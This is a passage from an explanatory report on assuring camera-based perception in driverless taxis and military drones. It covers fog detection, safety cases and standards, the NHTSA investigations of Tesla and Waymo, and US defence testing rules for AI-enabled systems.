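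*When and How Severely*, the June 2026 study of driving models under sensor noise, measures a related signal, changes in a model's explanation of its driving. The two NVIDIA researchers tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that plans a path from camera images and writes a short explanation of it. They applied eight disturbances to each of 1,996 recorded clips: four levels of noise, two densities of fog, darkening and brightening. The explanation changed in 34% of the resulting 15,968 cases. In those cases the planned path shifted 5.3 times as far, on average, as when the wording stayed the same. The size of the shift did not depend on how much of the wording changed.

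A change of explanation is therefore an informative warning in the laboratory, where researchers can compare the clear and disturbed versions of a scene, but a taxi in fog has only the disturbed version. The taxi could compare successive explanations, but those also change for good reasons, such as a traffic light turning red, and the study did not test this use. The researchers point out that the usual alternatives, which measure a network's uncertainty, generally require retraining the network or accessing its internal weights, and a carmaker that buys a finished model may be unable to do either.

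### Slowing down and stopping

Once the monitor recognises fog, the taxi can slow down if its detector still works at short range. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier example, a taxi that first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres can stop in time from about 40 km/h. At 8 metres, the limit falls to about 27 km/h. If a wet road halves the braking, the limit at 15 metres is 31 km/h.

To set these speeds, the taxi needs an estimate of the distance at which it will detect a pedestrian, not just a report of "fog" or "no fog". If the estimate is 20 metres, the taxi will drive at 49 km/h. If the true distance is only 15 metres, it will then hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. The distance also depends on the pedestrian's clothes, which measurements of the air can't show, so the company has to assume dark clothes when choosing the speed.

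Stopping altogether avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose the taxi halts in its lane and a human driver approaches from behind at 80 km/h, notices it at 50 metres and takes 1.5 seconds to react. With the same braking, that driver hits the taxi at about 58 km/h. The taxi should therefore leave the lane first, and to find a free space at the kerb it has to use the sensors that the fog has already weakened. The company needs evidence that the taxi can still detect people at crawling speed for as long as it takes to park. It also has to plan for the whole fleet, because fog may send hundreds of taxis looking for a kerb at once. (A military vehicle may have nowhere safe to stop at all.)

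An early alarm makes all this easier because the taxi can park while its detector still works well. It also makes the taxi stop more often for mist that never thickens.

### Limits that depend on the manoeuvre

Limits of this kind usually apply to everything a vehicle does in a given condition. *When and How Severely* argues for separate limits for each type of driving situation. The researchers added random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 10, 30, 50 or 70. For each situation, they set the limit at the strongest noise level that kept the average error of the planned path within 15% of its value on clean images. They also sorted the shifts in the path into six severity bands. The last column below gives the share of shifts in the two worst bands, counting only cases in which the explanation changed.

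| Situation | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval for the limit | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |

The severity figures are the more useful result. The model tolerated a lot of noise at stop signals, probably because signs and lights stand out. But when its explanation changed there, the shift was about four times as likely to be severe as in lane keeping, because wrongly going instead of stopping changes the path far more than drifting slightly in the lane. A company that knew only the noise limits would consider stop signals one of the safest situations. The severe bands are only a stand-in for danger, though,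 because the study did not record whether any path led to a collision.

The limits are much less certain. All six intervals include both 50 and 70, so the data do not establish that the situations differ in how much noise they tolerate. The study's overall limit is 50 instead of 70 because the average error across all the classified clips at a strength of 70 was 2.214 metres, just above the allowance of 2.209. The 15% rule also allows a larger increase in error in situations where the model was already inaccurate. On right turns, where the error on clean images was 3.11 metres, the rule allowed an increase of 47 centimetres, compared with only 20 in lane keeping.

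The company cannot use these limits for fog either. In the same researchers' tests, fog did the most harm at stop signals and during passing, two of the situations with the loosest limits for noise.

### Adding a different kind of sensor

With a second sensor, the taxi might not have to leave the road. Suppose the camera misses 1% of pedestrians in fog and a thermal camera misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% of encounters, the rate the fog budget allows. But if the thermal camera misses 30% of the people the camera misses, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%, three times the limit. The thermal camera's overall miss rate can be 10% in both cases, so testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference.

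Testing the two cameras together reveals correlated misses, but slowly. In 1,000 encounters, the camera would miss about ten people. If the cameras' misses were independent, the thermal camera would miss one of those ten on average, compared with three in the bad case. But independent cameras would both miss three or more of the ten about 7% of the time, so even 1,000 encounters cannot clearly separate the two cases.

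Engineers can look directly for shared causes of failure instead of waiting for sensors to miss the same object. Fog scatters both visible light and the near-infrared light of most lidars. Ice can cover two sensors mounted side by side. Detectors for different sensors may have learned from recordings in which the same people overlooked the same pedestrians when labelling. Using sensors that rely on different physics helps with fog but not necessarily with ice or labelling errors, and it does not guarantee good detection. Radio waves pass through fog fairly well, yet the radar detectors that Wang and colleagues tested did very badly in real fog.

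The 0.1% also assumes that the taxi brakes when either sensor detects someone. False alarms from the two sensors then add up. If the company reduces them by requiring both sensors to agree, the taxi fails to react to 10.9% of pedestrians, compared with 1% using the camera alone. If the software uses the camera's result whenever the two disagree, the miss rate is the same as with the camera alone.

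### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how a run-time monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), now sold as "FSD (Supervised)", performed on public roads. In correspondence with the agency, Tesla describes FSD as a level 2 driver assistance system. The monitor mainly warns the supervising driver, whereas a driverless taxi would have to act on the warning itself.

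In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor, and installed it by software update. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a CarComplaints.com article, identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day.

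On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly caused an injury.

NHTSA's first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), raised the question of who restricts the ODD, suggesting that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions. The taxi company makes that choice for its passengers, but Tesla leaves much of it to the driver. Tesla's owner's manual, in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. But Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a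 post about its trouble with fog, rain and sunlight.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with six more recent incidents still to examine. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

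A warning two seconds before a car reaches a stationary vehicle is nearly useless, even to an attentive driver. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 14 metres left for braking and still hits the vehicle at about 86 km/h.

Tesla told NHTSA that its updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation does not specify whether "affected" means an earlier alert or no crash at all. The share of bad conditions that the new monitor recognises cannbe calculated from these figures, because investigators started from crashes and the sample therefore lacks drives on which a warning came in time and nothing happened. The nine crashes do not give a crash rate either. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to under-report crashes.

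Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the updated monitor or which cars had it.

The figures that could settle much of this are among the 24 requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July. The agency asked for:

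- counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions for the old and new monitors, with their thresholds;
- the time from when an obscured area first comes into view to when the monitor recognises it, and from then to the alert;
- the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- any conditions of reduced visibility that the system cannot recognise.

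NHTSA also wanted to know why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The change could make false alarms less annoying, but drivers could also miss real ones more easily. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document's contents are not public.

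Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, including those on the crashes, the driver alerts and the radar document. The monitors' error counts were still due on 12 August. Outsiders may not see the answers soon, because Tesla has claimed confidentiality for much of what it submits. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

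By early December 2026, neither a recall nor an end to the analysis had been reported. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early users in November. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather but gives no measurements of how well the system recognises such weather. It also announces less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving modes, although the driver must still take over when the cameras fail.

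## Building the safety case, getting approval and watching after release

By this stage the taxi company has a risk target, a list of dangerous conditions, test results and a fog monitor. In the safety case, it uses these to argue that the taxi is safe enough to carry passengers, since none of them shows this by itself. An assessor or regulator then decides whether to accept the argument.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest of the three to leave out. If the detector found all 29 volunteers in a fog chamber, the company must still explain why the chamber resembles a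 street before that evidence can support a claim about the street.

### The fog argument

In the fog example, the top claim could be that the driverless taxi, running a named software version in a stated part of the city, has at most 10⁻⁷ hazardous misses per hour of operation. Below it, the company puts one claim for each triggering condition, with its share of the budget. The company also needs claims about combinations of conditions, the coverage of its scenarios and the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of. It must also claim that it will release the same software it tested.

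Fog's part of the budget is 10⁻⁸. If the taxi parks whenever its monitor recognises fog, the fog claim depends on four smaller claims. The details in this table are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised fog makes up at most 0.001% of operating hours | Weather records; 299 fog onsets, all recognised promptly | The onsets are independent | No onsets on unlit roads |
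| A pedestrian enters the taxi's path at most once per 100 hours of such fog | Fleet logs | People walk as often in this fog as in other fog | The logs omit anyone whom every sensor missed |
| The detector misses at most one in ten of these pedestrians | 29 encounters between a parked car and volunteers, none missed | The volunteers resemble people on the street | No children took part |
| After recognising fog, the taxi parks without hitting anyone | Track tests with a dummy; simulation | There is free space at the kerb | No test with many taxis parking at once |

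Writing the argument down this way exposes a mistake. Multiplying the first three figures gives 0.00001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸, which is the entire fog budget, so none is left for the risk that a taxi hits someone while parking. If the monitor recognised 99.5% of fog instead of 99%, half the budget would be left for parking, but the company would need 598 onsets instead of 299.

Combining the claims also lowers confidence, because four claims established at 95% each support only 80% for all four together. Restoring 95% overall requires establishing each claim at 98.75%, which raises the number of onsets needed again, from 598 to 875.

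The last column helps the company as well as the assessor, because the company can turn a stated gap into an operating restriction. For example, it can keep its taxis on lit roads until it has recorded fog onsets on unlit ones.

### What AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

AMLAS, which covers only the trained detector, has six stages: setting the scope, writing the requirements, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Across these stages, developers produce 34 documents and other artefacts and fill in ready-made argument patterns. They must verify the detector on data that played no part in training. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so it can help the company show that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in ten, but not that one in ten is the right limit.

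ISO/PAS 8800 connects the detector to the vehicle's other safety work. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* explains that the standard calls for a link in both directions between every AI safety requirement and the requirements for the data. If the company later finds mislabelled fog recordings, it can trace which claims relied on them. The standard also covers the period after release and requires a new approval before a modified AI system returns to operation.

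UL 4600 applies to the whole product, including maintenance and the people who support it remotely. It lists topics and known pitfalls that the safety case must address or give a reason for leaving out, but it sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim. If the taxis' fog monitors recognise less fog than the company promised, the indicator crosses its threshold and the company knows which claim is in doubt. A company that followed all three documents would still have to choose and defend the 10⁻⁷ itself.

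### SMIRK, a complete published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for a learned pedestrian detector, written while ISO 21448 was still a draft. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera detector determines whether the object is a person. If it is, an anomaly detector checks whether the image inside the bounding box resembles the training data, and SMIRK brakes only if it does.

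The team chose an easy operational design domain: a rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, they found the safety case became large. The table shows the results on the verification data. The first three rows give percentages of all images, including the roughly 3% that contained no person.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
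|---|---|---|---|
| People detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| People missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but they give two different limits for the last one. SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences. It fails under the 1% limit in the requirements and passes under the 3% limit in the tables of results. The discrepancy may be an editing error.

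The camera detector alone produced too many false detections, so the system needed the anomaly detector, which also multiplied the misses within 50 metres by about 18. The published breakdown by type of person shows that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses at all distances were of one figure, a male construction worker, whose miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The training data contained only people in casual and business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected the worker's clothes as unfamiliar. Once it had rejected a figure, it continued to do so for the rest of the encounter. The average miss rate stayed well within the 7% limit, so the system passed the safety case even though it had become much worse at detecting people who work on roads.

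The anomaly detector would not help much in fog either. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not tell people from cones and other simple shapes. The team therefore restricted it to the box around each detected person, so it has nothing to examine if fog hides the person from the camera detector.

The team also ran 25 complete braking scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed from 58 km/h when it hit them. Both tests counted as passed because the requirement was only to start braking. That may be fair, as no detector could have prevented a collision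 at that distance. But the result belongs in the safety argument for the whole vehicle, where someone has to decide whether the car should be driving that fast.

### A perception part rated as not safety-relevant

SMIRK's developers treated the detector as critical from the start. Manufacturers can instead leave a perception component out of the safety case because an earlier analysis rated it harmless. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, its exposure and how easily people can control it. The result is a safety integrity level from A to D or, for the lowest risks, "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

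Four Qualcomm researchers object to this practice in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (February 2026). In their example, a car offers hands-off driving only on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar nearby road for a motorway, the driver accepts the offer, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The ISO 26262 analysis rates this QM, which exempts the component, because the situation is rare and the driver is responsible for checking the road. However, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the residual risk of any hazard with some severity and some difficulty of control, including this one.

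Their objection is sound, and it applies with more force to a driverless taxi. By their rating table, the same hazard would rise from QM to level A if nobody could control it. Their proposed numbers need more work, though. They allow one wrong decision about the road in ten hours and suggest a target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, that is one wrong decision per 1,000 kilometres, so the two figures are compatible only if at most one wrong decision in a thousand leads to an undesired event. The safety case would have to demonstrate that. The researchers present the requirements as a proof of concept and recommend tightening them if tests show too much risk.

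### Judging the remaining risk at release

Even a careful safety case leaves some risk from scenarios nobody has listed. Before recommending release under Clause 12 of ISO 21448, developers have to use their search for unknown scenarios under Clause 11 to judge whether that risk is small enough.

Driving alone cannot show that the taxi's rate of hazardous misses from unknown causes is low enough. Suppose 1,000 taxis with safety drivers run day and night for a year, or 8.76 million hours, without one such miss. The zero-failure upper bound on the rate would still be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than three times the budget for all causes together. The company can strengthen the case by measuring how often new types of encounter still appear, or by counting milder events such as late detections. If it uses late detections, it must justify an assumed ratio of late detections to hazardous misses.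 The release decision will therefore rest partly on engineering opinion, and the safety case should identify which part.

A sceptical assessor can learn a lot from a few specific questions:

- Do the limits in the results match those in the requirements? In SMIRK's case, one does not.
- Who does worst under each measure? An average hid the construction worker.
- How many versions did the company test before this one passed? If it tries 20 independent versions that are all just at the limit, the chance that at least one passes a 95% test is 64%.
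- What result would have stopped the release, and did anyone write it down before the test?
- Which assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong, and who has tried to disprove it?

### Whether safety cases only confirm what their writers believe

The last of these questions concerns the main criticism of safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it is not.

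The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, most probably because fuel had reached a hot-air duct. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to document this. BAE Systems handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

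Independent assessment is the most common reply to this criticism, but it can fail too. The Nimrod's independent adviser was the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had approved the work when it should not have. An assessor needs enough time to check the evidence, the authority to refuse approval and no financial reason to grant it. The engineers who led the verification of SMIRK's detector had not helped to develop it, but they were not fully independent because they worked for a partner in the same project. Borg and colleagues also report that industry partners feared liability so much that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which makes it harder for an outsider to know who vouches for each claim.

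Another reply is to include counter-evidence in the document. In an approach called Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developers record "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false. For the taxi, one would be that the fog monitor fails in the same fog where the detector is worst. The company then has to refute the defeater, change the claim or leave the doubt visible in the document. This is probably the most useful reply, because it gives the writers a reason to look for problems. It still depends on somebody thinking of the right defeater and being willing to write it down.

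Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and colleagues proposed in 2011 that developers argue for safety and for confidence separately. In the safety argument, developers would record that the detector found all 29 volunteers. They would use the confidence argument to explain why 29 is enough, whether the encounters were independent and how they know the labels were right. Separating the arguments keeps a long list of successful tests from hiding a weak link between those tests and the claim, though the same optimistic people may write both.

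Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter. He wanted the people who operate the system to be their main writers, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

### Who decides before the vehicle is on the road

Legal systems differ in whether anyone outside the company examines the safety case before release. The main routes compare as follows.

| Route | Before release | Benchmark | Position in December 2026 |
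|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national authority audits the company's safety management, checks its documents and tests the vehicle | No unreasonable risk; 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indicative figure | In force since 2022; as adopted, limited to small series |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | An approval authority assesses the safety case and safety management; other participating countries recognise the approval | No unreasonable risk | Not yet in force |
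| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises the vehicle and names a company responsible for how it drives | Careful and competent human drivers | Law passed; government planned the full scheme for the second half of 2027 |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards, which do not test automated driving | No unreasonable risk, enforced through recalls | In use; states add their own permits |

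The EU's figure for deaths is the same number as the taxi's illustrative budget for hazardous misses. Not every miss kills someone, so the taxi's limit is stricter for the accidents it covers. The EU also lets manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it. The British benchmark has no number, so the company would have to estimate how a careful driver performs in fog. The Act addresses one-sided safety cases directly by making it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information.

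The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, voted for the UN regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also reported that the forum had approved the first global rules. The vote did not bring the regulation into force. Countries in the underlying agreement have six months to object under a notification by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. Individual countries can still decline to apply it.

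The forum also approved a parallel text, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises. It requires a safety management system, a safety case, a combination of virtual, track and road tests, and reporting after release. Unlike the regulation, it can be used in countries such as the United States that do not approve vehicles in advance. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group still listed safety-case requirements, monitoring in service and system updates as further work.

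The American route gives the least assurance before release, because no federal official has to read the safety case. It also produces a public record of failures that the other routes cannot yet match, because so many driverless taxis already operate in the United States. That record is the best available evidence of how monitoring works in practice.

### Waymo's chains and gates

Waymo's driverless taxis are a well-documented case of the field monitoring in Clause 13 of ISO 21448. NHTSA opened an investigation into them on 13 May 2024, partly because some had hit gates and chains. The agency cited seven such collisions, the earliest in December 2022. It told Waymo in writing that several of the incidents under investigation involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. A chain across a driveway is an example of a triggering condition in ordinary weather,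 because it is thin and hangs between two posts with open road behind it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo said that its own safety processes had already identified the problem and that software changes were in progress when the investigation began. It released the decisive update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December. Meanwhile, it told the agency of nine more collisions, the last on 11 December. Nobody was injured in any of the 16 collisions. On 1 May 2025, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall covering 1,212 vehicles, which met a reporting duty but involved no new repairs because the vehicles already had the new software. NHTSA closed the investigation that July, partly because of the recall, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

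Monitoring did work here, but two years passed between the first cited collision and the complete repair. The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the object, but doesn't give a count for each cause. A safety case would have to separate the two, because better detection doesn't help when the planner fails to respond to a chain that has already been detected.

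The filing also says that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gives no figure. A rough calculation shows how much driving would be needed to check this. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025), which opened a later case, reports that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. The 16 collisions therefore happened in fewer than 100 million miles, a rate of at least one per 6.25 million. By the zero-failure bound, about 19 million miles without another such collision, or some nine weeks of driving, would show that the rate had fallen below one per 6.25 million. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of that rate would take nearly two years without a collision.

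### When to reopen the argument

A company can decide in advance which events will reopen its safety case. In the fog example, a thousand taxis driving day and night should have at most 0.09 hazardous misses in fog per year. If that limit held, there would be only an 8% chance of one or more in the first year, so a single miss is enough reason to review the case. Because somebody may die in that miss, the company should also check the claims lower in the argument. If the monitor misses only 1% of fog onsets, there is less than a 2% chance that it will miss four or more in 100. The company could therefore count missed onsets by comparing its monitors with weather stations, and review the case if it finds four or more in 100.

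Waymo's later recalls show other reasons to reopen a safety argument. On 20 April 2026 an empty taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the taxi detected the water, slowed down and drove on. The creek swept it away. Because perception had worked, a safety case that measured only detection would not have revealed the problem. That same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its taxis may operate. But crews had already pulled another empty Waymo taxi from high water in the same city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). A review after that incident might have prevented the second loss.

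Developers need evidence that a repair works. In autumn 2025 Waymo's taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo installed new software by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said it believed the taxis now did better than human drivers in this situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on a recall. The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that most of the violations had happened after the repair.

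Incidents in a fleet can also share a cause. According to a filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, seven Waymo taxis drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco on 18 May 2026. The same software weakness caused all seven incidents, so they are closer to one discovery than to seven, but it could affect every taxi that met such a closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and began installing a software update on 16 June. In November, California barred Waymo's taxis from freeways because of a series of incidents in construction zones. The Straits Times reported that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall over closed lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy.

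After a software update, a company should reopen every claim whose evidence came from the part that changed. If the taxi company retrains its detector to recognise chains, it should reopen the claim about pedestrians in fog. Its figures for how often fog occurs remain valid, and so do its records of the monitor's performance if the monitor does not use the retrained network. If the company cannot tell which claims depend on the detector, it has to reopen them all.

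## How armed forces test and approve machine vision

Armed forces mostly test and approve their own weapons. The ministry that buys a drone also tests its camera detector and decides whether troops may use it. Any independent check therefore has to come from separate offices within the ministry. Outsiders can usually read the rules but not the test results.

An air force might want an armed drone whose detector can tell military trucks from buses, including in fog. Engineers can safely film buses in fog, but nobody can ethically test whether the drone would fire at a bus full of people, so the engineers have to rely largely on indirect evidence.

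### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons with autonomous functions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

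The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testing must also show that the weapon stays within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and that it stops or requests operator input if it cannot. The directive gives no number for "sufficient confidence". It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

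| Stage | What the programme has to show | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The proposed weapon complies with the directive | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Developmental testing | Where the system works and fails while engineers are still building it | Government test teams, overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering |
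| Operational testing | The system is effective and suitable in realistic military use | Operational test agencies; a central test director oversees selected programmes |
| Before fielding | The finished weapon complies with the directive | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| After fielding | Updates have not weakened critical safety features | The armed service concerned, with the central testing offices |

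Many weapons need neither of the two senior approvals. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones. The drone in the example would need both approvals if it chose which trucks to attack, but neither if an operator selected each one, even though the same detector would make the same errors in fog. The directive does not cover unarmed surveillance drones.

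Much therefore depends on how officials classify a weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Outsiders also cannot easily check how officials apply the definitions. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review in the directive's 2012 version, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Asked about this in January 2023, a defence official declined to comment on individual weapons.

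#### Data that developers have not seen

Operational testing has its own rules for AI. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, took effect on 9 December 2024. As issued, it divides data into four sets:

- training data, from which developers build the model;
- validation data, which they use to tune it;
- test data, which developers and testers share;
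- independent test data, which testers keep from the developers.

The independent set must include unfamiliar examples and may not contain any item from the other three. This stops developers from tuning the model to the final test, but successive frames from one flight still count as different items. If they are split between the training data and the independent set, the detector will look better than it is. Testers should therefore keep all frames from a flight in the same set, and preferably use flights on different days for training and independent testing.

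The manual suggests measuring how well the test data match the operating environment, including which features occur together. For the drone, this could reveal that a data set has plenty of fog and buses but no buses in fog. The test strategy must also include simulation to cover "infrequent and dangerous conditions", and a plan for validating that simulation.

These procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. It would cover a detector trained on labelled photographs, but not a generative model that describes the scene in words.

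### Too many conditions to test

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can shift with small changes in input, and developers often update the software quickly. This makes it difficult to generalise from particular tests.

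In September 2025, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) concluded that the whole system needs comprehensive testing because learned components may have no physical model that can consistently predict their outputs. Yet it also estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations of conditions.

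The estimate is plausible. The September guidebook lists about ten weather factors, including sun angle and visibility, as well as terrain, bystanders, wildlife, enemy actions and friendly forces. Forty factors with only two levels each form about 1.1 trillion combinations. A programme of 1,000 live flights would sample roughly one in a billion of them.

According to the guidebook, simulation is expected to examine trillions of scenarios. This is possible in principle. If each scenario lasts a minute and the simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, 100,000 processors would finish a trillion scenarios in about ten weeks.

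Boundary search uses simulation more selectively, to find where performance changes quickly. Suppose the simulated drone reliably recognises trucks when visibility is 400 metres but almost never at 100 metres. The software tries the midpoint, keeps the half in which performance drops, and repeats. Four steps narrow the drop to a band about 19 metres wide. This takes six settings, including the two end points, while an equally fine, evenly spaced grid would take 17. Each setting needs many runs because the results vary. The test team can then concentrate its real flights in and around that band.

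If the simulator puts the drop at the wrong visibility, those flights will probably reveal the mistake. But as with the taxi's simulator, the search cannot find a weakness that the simulation omits. The guidebook says the method needs sufficiently representative models.

Run-time assurance surrounds the learned system with conventional, predictable software that can take control from it. One benefit, according to the guidebook, is that teams can test more aggressively. If the drone heads for the edge of the test range, the outer software can use satellite positioning to turn it back. However, that software cannot detect that the learned system has mistaken a bus for a truck unless it has another source of information about the vehicle. The guidebook calls it a significant challenge to define the safe boundary and check it in real time.

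The guidebook recommends bringing the evidence together in an assurance case, which has much the same structure as the taxi's safety case but can also cover security and fitness for the mission. It recommends recording reasons a claim might be false, and suggests AMLAS for learned components. It also says that overall confidence in such a case is difficult to assess.

### How task-based certification works

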